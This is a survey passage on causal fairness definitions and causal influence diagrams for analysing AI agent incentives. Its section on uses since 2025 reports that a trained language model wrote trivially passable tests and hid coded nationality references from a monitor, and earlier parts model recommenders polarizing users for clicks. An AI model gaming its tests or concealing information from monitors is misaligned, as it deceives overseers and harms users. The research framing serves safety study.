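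This test differs from the 2017 definition, and the two can give opposite results. Changing A from 0 to 1 while leaving Q at 3 doesn't change the predictor Ŷ = Q, which passes, but it lowers Ŷ = Q − 2A from 3 to 1, so that predictor fails. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, use both kinds of comparison on tables of personal data. In one they change only the attribute, and in the other they ask a language model which other features would have changed with it. They then find the neural network layers that carry the attribute's effect and adjust the activations there. They report that this improves counterfactual fairness on several tasks, but the second comparison relies on the language model's predictions about causal effects.

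Changing a patient's gender in a prompt also changes the wording, and language models are sensitive to wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9 percent of the time, while paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1 percent of the time. They also repeated an earlier study of medical advice, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changed about as many words. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect, and all 5 involved more colorful language, not gender. The samples had only 100 cases, so the tests could have missed modest gender effects.

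The same method did find bias in biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography to describe a woman made Qwen3-32B less likely to answer "professor", though the shift was rarely large enough to change its answer. A model that changes a diagnosis when a sentence is reworded still fails a test that requires its output to stay the same, but that failure isn't evidence of sexism.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, studied how such bias arises in training. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. Following a policy written with domain experts, a language model labeled whether the difference in each pair should affect the answer. For example, it should affect the answer to a request to list notable women filmmakers, but not cooking instructions. These labels partly fill the role of the causal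 graph in the original definition.

Researchers started with a small model fine-tuned on prompts that never mentioned people, then used reinforcement learning to train it to get higher scores from a reward model, which rates the quality of answers. The answers became more helpful but more biased. When the reward model scored the same answer to two versions of a prompt, it gave the higher score to the version with a white person 69.0 percent of the time, and to the version with a man 73.8 percent of the time.

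That general preference doesn't affect the training, which compares only answers to the same prompt. The damage comes from a smaller effect, a bonus the reward model gives an answer when scoring it under the prompt it was written for. This bonus teaches the language model to tailor its answers to race and gender even when race and gender are irrelevant. The most successful remedy swaps the gender or race words in the answers to one prompt, scores them alongside the answers to the other prompt, and penalizes any difference in the average score. It kept most of the gain in helpfulness, and three language models acting as judges gave it the best ratings for even treatment.

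None of the remedies stopped the bias from growing. Part of the evidence comes from DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people. In two other models, Yang and colleagues could not distinguish the effects of demographic changes on this test from those of paraphrases, so some of the measured growth in bias may be growing sensitivity to wording. Such sensitivity is less likely to explain the stereotypes and unrequested remarks about race or gender that the judges found in the open-ended answers of the model trained without a remedy.

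## Path-specific fairness

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of a sensitive attribute on a decision, including effects that many people would accept. The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. In a set of 4,526 applications that Chiappa analyzes, the university admitted about 45 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and after adjusting for department, they were admitted at a slightly higher rate than men.

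For example, a university could have two departments that each admit men and women at the same rate, 60 percent in the first and 20 percent in the second. If 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women apply to the first, and everyone else applies to the second, the university admits 52 percent of the men and 28 percent of the women.

In Pearl's graph of the case, gender affects admission along two paths, one direct and one through the choice of department. He argued that only the direct path would be discrimination, so Berkeley was not discriminating against women.

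Everitt and colleagues point out that this reading assumes the university used department choice to fit the right number of students into each department. If it had instead lowered admission rates in the departments that women preferred, to keep women out, the effect along the same path would be discriminatory. The graph would look the same in both cases, so Everitt and colleagues suggest asking whether the university's objective gives it a reason to infer applicants' gender.

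### Effects along chosen paths

To treat the two paths differently, one has to measure them separately. Pearl's 2001 paper did this with nested counterfactuals, which set the attribute to different values along different paths. Let a′ be the baseline value of the attribute A, let a be the other value, and let M be a mediator. The direct effect of A on Y is

E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]

The direct effect is E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)], where the first term is the average outcome if A were a but M kept the value it would have had under a′. The indirect effect is E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a′))], and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

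Nabi and Shpitser note that the direct effect matches the question an American court asked about employment discrimination, which is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race (A) had been different and everything else (M) had been the same. Researchers can estimate this effect by sending employers identical résumés under white-sounding and African-American-sounding names.

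In a causal graph, the path-specific effect of A along a set of paths π is the average outcome when A is set to a along π and to a′ along all other paths, minus the average outcome when A is set to a′ along every path. Safety researchers later applied the same idea to the effects of an AI agent's actions.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) uses an example in which race A affects educational opportunities E, which affect both college preparation M and an admissions test score T. Preparation also affects the score. A college might accept the effect of race that passes through preparation but object to the path A → E → T, which may reflect access to test coaching. The table below uses invented equations and an applicant whose background factors are all zero.

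| Variable | Equation | A = 0 | A = 1 | A = 1 only along A → E → T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities E | 6 − 2A | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Preparation M | E | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Score T | E + M | 12 | 8 | 10 |

The total effect of race on the score is −4, and the effect along A → E → T is −2. The remaining −2 passes through preparation.

In the last column, E is 4 when it affects the score and 6 when it affects preparation. No experiment can give one person both values at once. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that this conflict can make a path-specific effect impossible to estimate, even from experiments. The problem arises when a chosen path and an unchosen path follow the same route from the attribute to some variable and then separate, as they do here at E.

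For example, suppose a college admits only students who are well prepared despite having gone to a bad school. All students from good schools are well prepared and no others are, so nobody qualifies. Half of each group goes to a good school. In one model, a student's group has no effect on which school they attend. In the other, every student would have gone to the other kind of school if they had been in the other group. Any experiment would have the same results under both models. If group changes only along the path from group to school to admission, and preparation stays as it was, the college still admits nobody in the first model. In the second, it admits the half of students who are well prepared and now count as coming from a bad school. The effect is 0 or 50 percentage points, and experiments can't determine which. The equations in the table avoid this problem only because they assume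 that race has the same effect on everyone's opportunities.

A second obstacle is that observational data generally can't separate the direct effect from the indirect one if an unrecorded cause affects both a mediator and the outcome. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the hidden cause, or limiting a larger effect that includes the unfair paths and can be estimated. Limiting the larger effect is safe only if its parts all have the same sign, since otherwise they could cancel. A third option is to calculate a range of possible values for the unfair effect, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) presents an algorithm for this that applies to any counterfactual probability.

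Nabi and Shpitser reject a fourth approach, which deletes arrows from the graph until the effect can be estimated. They call this "redefining success" because, if the original graph was right, removing discrimination according to the altered graph might not remove it in the real world.

### Splitting up a gap

Zhang and Bareinboim use records of past decisions and a causal graph to divide the observed gap between two groups into three parts. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) illustrate this in *Mind the Gap* with a small hiring model, in which 50 percent of female applicants and 70 percent of male applicants have a PhD. An applicant's chance of being hired is 10 percent, plus 10 percentage points for being a man and 50 for having a PhD. The company therefore hires 35 percent of the women and 55 percent of the men.

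1. If the company treated the women as men but their degrees stayed the same, it would hire 45 percent of them. The direct effect is 10 points.
2. If the women also had the degrees they would have had as men, it would hire 55 percent. The indirect effect is another 10 points.
3. Any gap that remains between this figure and the men's actual rate is the spurious effect, which comes from common causes of gender and hiring. Here it is zero.

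The three parts always add up to the observed gap. To show why the third part is needed, Zhang and Bareinboim simulated a company that hires only highly educated applicants, in a society where education makes people less religious. The gap in hiring between believers and non-believers was as large as it could be, but six existing measures, including the total, direct and indirect effects, were all zero. Religion had no effect on hiring, and the gap arose because education affected both.

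Whether such a gap is discrimination is debatable. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains that causal definitions of fairness usually permit these paths because they don't carry effects of the attribute. Zhang and Bareinboim treat them as a possible form of discrimination, since a bank can exclude a racial group by refusing loans to certain neighborhoods. Their method measures each part of the gap, but others must decide which parts are acceptable.

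Measuring the parts separately also reveals discrimination that doesn't show in the total. In an example from *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), women do their jobs better than men, but direct discrimination against them exactly cancels this advantage, so the measure of counterfactual fairness is zero.

### Building a fair predictor

Kilbertus and colleagues label variables instead of paths. A resolving variable is one that the attribute affects in a way people accept, such as department choice at Berkeley. A proxy is a variable, such as a person's name, that is closely related to the attribute and should not affect the decision. A skeptic objects to every path from the attribute to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, while a more benevolent observer accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy.

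Removing the influence of a proxy requires the graph, the equations and training data. Suppose the proxy P depends on the attribute A, and a useful feature is X = 3A + 2P + noise. Intervening to raise P by one unit raises X by 2, so a predictor based only on X − 2P is unaffected by interventions on P. Each unit of A still raises X − 2P by 3 through A's direct path to X, which the benevolent observer allows. An analyst who ignored the graph might regress X on P alone and subtract the fitted values, which would remove the wrong amount because A is a common cause of both.

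Resolving variables are harder to handle because the predictor generally has to use the sensitive attribute as an input to keep their influence while removing the rest. Kilbertus and colleagues ran no experiments, and their main result is a proof, based on the two scenarios of Hardt, Price and Srebro, that no test using only the data can determine in general whether the best predictor bypasses the resolving variables.

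Nabi and Shpitser limit the unfair effect during training. The analyst supplies data, a causal graph, a list of unfair paths and an allowed range for the effect along them. The method then finds the model that best fits the data while keeping the estimated effect within that range. Nabi and Shpitser describe the result as a "fair world" that is as close as possible to ours. New applicants still come from the unfair world, which has affected their features, so the method replaces some of those features with an average over the values they might have had in the fair world.

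They tested this on the COMPAS data, counting only the direct path from race to reoffending as unfair. In an ordinary model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Requiring this number to be between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent. Leaving race out of the model instead reduced accuracy to 64.0 percent.

They also estimated that the number for COMPAS itself was 2.1, and called the tool "severely discriminatory". But COMPAS doesn't use race, and they had neither its formula nor all of its inputs. A direct arrow represents every route the graph leaves out, so the estimate may reflect inputs such as family history. They also treated the path through prior convictions as fair, for illustration, although convictions may partly reflect where police patrol.

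Chiappa objected that averaging discards too much information about the individual. Her method, developed with Thomas Gillam, corrects the affected features instead. Suppose an applicant in the test-score example has A = 1, E = 4, M = 4 and a score of 9, one point more than E + M. The method keeps the extra point and sets A to 0 only along the unfair path, which changes E to 6 in the equation for the score. The corrected score is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11.

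When the equations are unknown, Chiappa estimates them with neural networks. If the estimated model is wrong, the background factors can contain information about the attribute, so she adds a training penalty for differences in these factors' distribution between groups.

| Data | Method | Unfair paths | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Nabi and Shpitser | Race directly | 67.8% | 66.4% |
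| Adult (incomes) | Nabi and Shpitser | Sex directly and through marital status | 82% | 72% |
| Adult (incomes) | Chiappa | Same | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| Berkeley, with added bias | Chiappa | Gender directly | 71.6% | 67.1% |
| German Credit (loans) | Chiappa | Sex directly and through savings, checking account and housing | 76.0% | 76.0% |

The Berkeley test is the most informative because Chiappa added the discrimination against women herself, so she knew what a fair predictor should achieve. Predicting from department choice alone gave 67.9 percent accuracy, so the correction lost little legitimate information. In the other tests, the outcomes used to measure accuracy may themselves contain the unfair effect. A fair predictor might score lower because it is fair, and a high score doesn't show that the unfair effect is gone.

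On the income data, Nabi and Shpitser's method averaged over marital status, education, occupation and working hours. That left only sex, age and nationality to distinguish people, which probably explains most of the drop in accuracy to 72 percent. With longer training, the accuracy of Chiappa's method also fell, to 74.0 percent. She describes that as the level of a dummy classifier, and Nabi and Shpitser's 72 percent is below it.

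### Who decides which paths are unfair

None of these methods can determine which paths are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser call this a "domain specific issue" and give the example of a physical fitness test. Gender affects the result, and the result affects hiring, which may be fine for construction workers but not for accountants. Nabi and Shpitser take human intuition as the gold standard for judging a definition of fairness. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) suggests getting input from policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the general public.

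Plecko and Bareinboim draw on the legal idea of business necessity, which may justify an employer in using some information even if doing so creates a gap between groups. This can settle which factors an employer may use, but someone still has to judge what the job needs. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* that the effect training adds along a path may also matter. The Berkeley case shows that whether a path is fair can also depend on intentions that outsiders can't observe.

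The causal graph at least makes the disagreement easier to locate. Two people might accept the same graph for COMPAS and the same estimated effect along every path, yet disagree about whether prior convictions are a legitimate reason to keep someone in jail. If they had only a single number for the gap between groups, they might not notice that they disagreed about this.

### Do fair policies leave everyone worse off?

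Nilforoshan and colleagues studied what happens when an institution chooses the best policy that satisfies a causal definition of fairness. They considered a college with limited places, whose decision makers all want more graduates but differ in how much they value racial diversity, though none dislikes it. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if the college could adopt another policy that all the decision makers prefer.

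They proved that for almost every possible population, all policies that satisfy path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, are dominated in this way. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a population drawn at random from any smooth distribution over populations has zero probability of being one. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy under each causal definition produced both fewer graduates and a less diverse class than some alternative.

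Sometimes path-specific fairness permits only a lottery. Suppose the college sees each applicant's race and test score, and fairness must hold for every combination of the two. The argument has three steps:

1. Take the applicants with the highest chance of admission, say 40 percent. Fairness requires this to equal the average chance they would have had with the scores they would have gotten in the other group.
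2. If they could have gotten any score in the other group, this average covers everyone in that group. Nobody has a chance above 40 percent, so the average can be 40 percent only if everyone in the other group has exactly that chance.
3. Anyone else in the first group must also match an average over the other group, so their chance is 40 percent too.

If the college also considered age, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

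The argument fails if race shifts everyone's score by the same amount, so the earlier school example, where Q = 2A + u, has a useful fair predictor, Q − 2A. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unrealistic. If the effect varies unpredictably from person to person, as in Silva's version with two imperfectly correlated background factors, a decision based on Q and A can satisfy counterfactual fairness only by ignoring both. The definitions of Nabi and Shpitser and of Zhang and Bareinboim compare averages over broader groups, so they don't require a lottery, but the policies that satisfy them are still typically dominated.

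The theorem shows that a better policy exists, but not how much better it is. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem isn't specific to causal definitions. The policies that beat the fair ones generally set a separate cutoff for each race. American colleges may not be allowed to use them, because the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023.

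The more basic dispute is about whether outcomes are all that matters. The decision makers in the theorem care only about who graduates and how diverse the class is, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who thinks it is wrong to reject a person because of race, whatever the consequences. Nabi and Shpitser had already accepted such losses, writing that ignoring some information is unavoidable because using it as effectively as possible is what makes the decision discriminatory. Silva points out that an admissions office can apply other rules after making a fair prediction, but if those rules depend on race or its effects, the final decision may no longer satisfy the criterion.

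Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints and choose the policy with the best expected results, counting diversity among them. This still requires causal reasoning, because the college has to estimate whether each applicant would graduate if admitted. The college also has to decide how many graduates it would give up for a more diverse class, which is as much a value judgment as labeling a path unfair.

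## Causal influence diagrams and agent incentives

The college in Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem chooses the policy that best achieves its goal. Safety researchers build this assumption into the graph with a causal influence diagram (CID), a causal graph in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are the utilities it maximizes. The agent could be a person or a university, but in this research it is usually a machine learning system whose utility is whatever its designers reward, such as clicks.

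An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent observes the variable the arrow comes from before deciding. All other arrows keep their usual meaning.

Calculating with a CID also requires equations. Everitt and colleagues (2021) define a structural causal influence model, in which every variable except the decision has a function. The agent supplies the missing function by choosing a policy π, a rule that turns its observations into a decision. Adding the policy gives an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as before. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility, E_π[U], where U is the sum of all the utility nodes.

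Howard and Matheson drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict what an agent will do, assuming that training will produce an optimal policy. As Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, the analyst doesn't need to know how the agent works inside, only that it is "smart enough" to do what serves its goal. For example, someone who has never read a chess program's code can still expect it to capture an undefended queen.

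### A recommender and its users

The main safety example in the 2021 paper is the algorithm that recommends posts and might polarize a user to get more clicks. The diagram has five nodes:

- The user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the algorithm observes.
- The posts are the decision.
- The original opinions and the posts both affect the user's opinions after reading, called the influenced opinions.
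- The posts and the influenced opinions both affect clicks, which are the utility.

This example uses invented numbers to show how this can go wrong. Suppose the user starts with mild opinions, calm posts keep those opinions mild, and angry posts polarize them. The table gives the expected number of clicks.

| | User has mild opinions | User has polarized opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 5 | 2 |
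| Angry posts | 4 | 8 |

A mild user prefers calm posts. But angry posts change the user, who then clicks 8 times, so the optimal policy is to show angry posts.

### Value of information

A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it. In symbols, X has value of information if

max_π E_π[U] with a link from X to the decision > max_π E_π[U] without that link

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, by van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), gives a minimal example of value of information. An agent gets a utility of 1 for correctly guessing a coin flip and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin before guessing raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 1, so the value of information is 0.5. Asking for a variable's value of information makes sense only if the decision doesn't affect that variable, because otherwise a link from the variable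 to the decision would create a loop.

The graphical test uses d-separation. A variable can have value of information only if, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, an open path connects it to a utility that the decision affects. Everitt and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with an app that recommends how many calories a person should eat to stay fit. The right amount depends on the person's physical activity, which the app can't observe. The app sees a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count. Physical activity has value of information, and so does the step count, which is evidence about activity. The estimated distance has none, because the step count blocks its only path to fitness.

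Deleting the information links from all such useless observations produces the reduced graph. In the app's case, the link from estimated distance to the recommendation disappears. The deletion is harmless because at least one optimal policy ignores all of these observations. The reduced graph keeps only the routes by which a variable could matter to an optimal agent.

### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by setting it. Formally, the agent gets to choose a new function g for X along with its policy, and X has value of control if

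max_{π, g} E_π[U_g] > max_π E_π[U]

where U_g is the utility when g determines X. The new function may use only the direct causes that X already has in the graph. X can have value of control only if a chain of arrows, all pointing forward, leads from X to a utility in the reduced graph.

The step count passes this test because a chain runs from it through the recommendation to fitness. The recorded count doesn't directly improve fitness, but a more accurate tracker would lead to better recommendations. The estimated distance fails because its only chain to fitness went through the deleted link.

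Carey and colleagues point out that value of control overstates what an agent has reason to do, because a variable can have it even when the agent cannot influence that variable. A chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program has no way to cause it. In the recommender's diagram, the user's original opinions have value of control, although no post can change what the user thought before reading it.

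### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent's decision can actually affect the variable, and that its utility depends on that effect. Everitt and colleagues (2021) say there is one on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there are some observations o and some alternative decision d such that

E_π*[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E_π*[U | o]

Here U(X(d)) is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else still followed the agent's actual decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, suggest imagining two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in all other ways. If changing the first copy changes the utility, the agent has an incentive to control X.

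In the example, the optimal policy shows angry posts and gets 8 clicks. If the user read the angry posts but had the opinions that calm posts would have produced, the policy would get 4 clicks. Because this change in opinions alone changes the number of clicks, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

This is the indirect effect from the fairness papers, with the agent's decision in place of the sensitive attribute and the user's opinions as the mediator. A fairness researcher might use it to measure how much of a hiring gap passes through education. Here, 4 of the recommender's 8 clicks pass through changes in the user's opinions.

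The graphical test requires a chain of forward arrows from the decision through X to a utility. The recommender's diagram has such a chain, from posts to influenced opinions to clicks. All three tests give the following results for this diagram.

| Variable | Value of information | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
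| Model of opinions | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Influenced opinions | Not applicable | Possible | Possible |
| Clicks | Not applicable | Possible | Possible |

The same pattern appears in a simple model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees the state of its environment, acts, and gets a reward that depends on the next state. As *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* explains, the agent would benefit from observing or controlling the starting state but can't control it. It has instrumental control incentives only on the next state and the reward.

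An instrumental control incentive isn't proof of manipulation. If polarized users clicked only 3 times on angry posts, the best policy would be to show calm posts and get 5 clicks. The incentive on opinions would remain, since the same calm posts would get only 2 clicks from a polarized user, but in this case the recommender would gain by keeping the user's opinions mild. The definition requires only that the two utilities differ, so the direction of the agent's influence has to be worked out separately.

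### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. In the new diagram, the utility depends on the posts and on the model of the user's original opinions. Posts still influence the user's opinions, but the influenced opinions no longer affect the utility, so the recommender no longer has an instrumental control incentive on them. It still has one on predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts the user would like.

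In the example, a good predictor would estimate 5 clicks on calm posts and 4 on angry posts, the numbers for a mild user. The recommender would then show calm posts. The company would get 5 real clicks instead of 8, so removing the incentive would reduce its revenue.

The method works only if the prediction is about the original user. If the company trains the predictor on users whom earlier posts have polarized, its prediction for angry posts may be 8 clicks, and the recommender will show those posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on how many clicks each post gets when shown on its own. This would keep the effects of earlier posts in a series out of the prediction, provided the company can collect such data.

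Removing the instrumental control incentive means that the recommender gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but they can still change as a side effect, even with a good predictor. This could happen if the posts that a user with mild opinions enjoys most are also polarizing. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers predictable side effects as well as changes that help the agent get utility.

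### What the tests prove

Each of the three tests is sound and complete. Soundness means that if a test rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has it, whatever the equations. For instrumental control incentives, the proof of soundness has two cases. If no chain of arrows leads from the decision to X, changing the decision leaves X unchanged. If no chain leads from X to a utility, changing X leaves the utility unchanged. In both cases, U(X(d)) equals U.

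The test can prove that an incentive is absent. If it doesn't rule an incentive out, completeness means that at least one model with that graph has it, so no better test is possible without information beyond the graph. A particular system with that graph may still lack the incentive, because effects can cancel or be too weak to change the best decision.

Everitt and colleagues prove completeness by constructing a model for any graph that passes the test. Colliders complicate the construction for value of information. Suppose an agent must guess a hidden bit Q and observes a signal that equals Q if a coin lands heads and the opposite of Q if it lands tails. The signal is a collider because both Q and the coin affect it. The coin is independent of Q, and the signal alone is useless, but together they reveal Q, so the coin has value of information.

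Researchers had known since the 1990s that the value of information test was sound, but a 1999 attempt to prove it complete contained an error. Everitt and colleagues published a correct proof. Bareinboim, one of the fairness researchers, co-wrote two 2020 papers that independently reached the same result.

Value of control and instrumental control incentives also depend on every arrow being causal. Suppose an agent chooses D = 0 or 1, a variable W copies D, and the utility is W + D. A diagram that leaves out the arrow from W to the utility, with the utility written as 2D, still correctly predicts the result of every policy. But it shows no incentive to control W, and the correct diagram does. To find the mistake, one would have to change W separately from D or know how the utility is calculated.

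Designers often do know this, because they write the objective and choose what the system observes. They know less about how people respond to the system, such as how much a post changes its readers' opinions. The tests also assume an optimal agent, but training can produce a system that misses opportunities to manipulate or has habits its reward doesn't explain.

Carey's main criticism is that the tests show only whether an incentive can exist, not how strong it is. Measuring its strength means estimating a quantity like the 4 clicks above, which come from a user who reads angry posts but has the opinions that calm posts would have produced. Nobody can observe such a user, and fairness researchers met the same obstacle with path-specific effects. Carey thinks researchers will need either extra assumptions or definitions that are easier to test. By 2024 only a handful of studies had tried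 the incentive concepts in experiments.

### Several decisions, several agents

The 2021 results cover diagrams with a single decision. This is enough for a system that makes one prediction. A longer task also fits if one treats the choice of an entire policy as one decision, but then the diagram no longer shows at which step an incentive arises. Another option is to study each decision separately while holding the others fixed, but the others may adapt.

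Van Merwijk and colleagues extended the value of information test to CIDs with several decisions. Deleting one useless information link can make another useless, so their test keeps deleting useless links until none remain. For a given graph, a variable outside the agent's control has value of information in at least one model if and only if its link survives. They released software for the test. Researchers can also build and analyze CIDs with the free Python library PyCID.

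This result requires that the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers everything always meets this condition. The result also excludes memories of the agent's own past decisions. For example, if an agent makes two decisions that both affect its utility, and observes the first before making the second, the link from the first decision to the second passes the test but has no value, because the agent can choose the best pair of decisions in advance.

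Agents that forget are harder to analyze. Carey showed that many observations that existing tests can't prove useless may be useful, but as of 2024 there was no complete test for this case. One difficulty is that an agent can store information in its other decisions, much as a person might leave a note, and then not need the observation later.

The single-decision tests can miss incentives when there are several agents. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of actor-critic learning, in which one part of a system, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's utility is its score. If the critic's scores are fixed, no chain leads from the action through the state of the world to the score, so the test finds no incentive to control the state. But the critic learns to predict real rewards, so it gives high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states,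 and the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the state. Similarly, a click predictor that continually learns from the recommender's own users could bring back the incentive to polarize them.

Extra information can even hurt an agent that faces other agents, since an opponent who knows the agent has it may play more cautiously. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced influence diagrams with several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities, in the early 2000s. Safety researchers later combined these diagrams with Pearl's causal models to form structural causal games. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) draws on this work and observes that economists have been slow to adopt Pearl's graphs.

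### Uses since 2025

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible over a series of steps, so the agent may use an early step to make later rewards easier to get. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind train the agent on each step separately. The reward for a step includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, but not what actually happens later. They prove that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has instrumental control incentives on all future states and rewards, while an agent trained with their method has them only on those of the current step.

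They tested this on versions of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to get high rewards by writing tests that were trivial to pass, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with the new method got lower measured rewards but wrote better programs.

Another of their experiments is close to the fairness literature. The model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to approve it, in a setting where the applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed. A monitor checked the rewritten text for mentions of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide a coded reference to the nationality in the rewritten text and use it for the decision. The new method prevented this, because the model got no extra reward for rewriting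 the application in a way that made the decision easier.

The protection depends on what the overseer knows. When Farquhar and colleagues let the overseer's approval depend on what happened after the action, the cheating could return. This resembles the recommender's problem, where a click predictor trained on polarized users brings back the incentive to polarize them. Farquhar and colleagues' agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step. They warn that their method only removes an incentive that training creates, so it doesn't guarantee good behavior from a model that has acquired other goals.

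*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalize the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) offers a procedure for drawing influence diagrams, which people usually draw by hand. The procedure starts from a causal graph and adds a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, not only through its effects. Arrows run into the node from that variable and the variables it directly affects.

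*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language model draw a CID of its task before acting. The model identifies the outside factors, the available actions and its goals, acts according to the diagram, and revises it as it learns more. This returns influence diagrams to Howard and Matheson's original purpose of helping a decision maker decide. People can inspect and correct the diagram, but the agent that draws it is the same one whose safety is in question.

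## Response incentives and their link to counterfactual fairness

Path-specific fairness requires someone to label each path from a sensitive attribute to a decision as fair or unfair. For the Berkeley case, Everitt and colleagues (2019) proposed asking instead whether the university has a reason to infer applicants' gender. They compare two universities that both want good students and use department choice in admissions. The first also wants the right number of students in each department, while the second secretly wants fewer women.

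Gender affects admission along the same path in both universities, but it has value of information only for the second, which secretly wants to admit fewer women. In the earlier example, 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women apply to the first of two departments, so if equal numbers of men and women apply, 80 percent of the applicants to the second department are women. The second university can admit fewer women by cutting places in that department, but it would do better if it could see each applicant's gender. The first university only wants to fill its departments and already knows which one each applicant chose, so knowing their gender would not help it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the second university may be guilty of disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or gender.

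This approach depends on knowing the decision maker's objective. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider may be unable to find out a university's real objective, and they compare this to the difficulty of labeling paths correctly. They consider the approach better suited to machine learning, where developers choose the objective and the inputs.

### The response incentive

Counterfactual fairness concerns whether a sensitive attribute affects a decision. Value of information does not capture this dependence, because it measures what an agent would gain by learning a variable's value. Carey and colleagues (2020) defined the response incentive to capture it, and Everitt and colleagues (2021) included the concept in their fuller account of incentives.

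A policy responds to a variable X if setting X to some value x would change the decision D in at least one case:

D(x) ≠ D for some value x and some values of the background factors

A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to an intervention on X. The agent chooses its policy before the intervention and can't revise it afterward, but its decision may change because the policy's inputs change.

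Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, give the example of Mr. Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived. His best policy is to water when the forecast is dry, so he has an incentive to respond to the forecast. Because the weather affects the forecast, he also has an incentive to respond to the weather itself, even though he can't see it. He has no incentive to respond to the newspaper.

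The definition requires *every* optimal policy to respond because an agent can respond to something without gaining from it. On a day when watering and not watering are equally good, Mr. Jones could base his choice on the newspaper and still have an optimal policy. But a policy that ignores the newspaper is just as good, so he has no incentive to respond to it.

The graphical test uses the reduced graph, which omits links from useless observations to the decision. X can have a response incentive only if this graph has a directed path from X to the decision. In the Mr. Jones example, the reduced graph keeps the path from weather to forecast to watering but omits the link from the newspaper to watering.

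The test is sound because at least one optimal policy uses only the useful observations. If no chain leads from X to any of them, changing X can't change that policy's decision. The test is also complete, which Everitt and colleagues prove by constructing a model. In its simplest version, S is a coin flip worth −1 or 1, and X equals 1. The agent observes W = X × S, chooses D from −1, 0 and 1, and gets a utility of D × S. Every optimal policy chooses D = W, which always earns 1. Setting X to 0 makes W equal 0 for both values of S. The agent then can't tell which value S has, so its decision changes for at least one of them.

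### The theorem

Everitt and colleagues (2021) apply the definition of counterfactual fairness to policies, replacing the prediction with the agent's decision and the other facts about the person with the agent's observations. They prove that, in a model with a single decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute A if and only if A has a response incentive.

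In one half of the proof, A has no response incentive, so some optimal policy makes the same decision whatever value A takes. That policy is counterfactually fair, so not all optimal policies are unfair.

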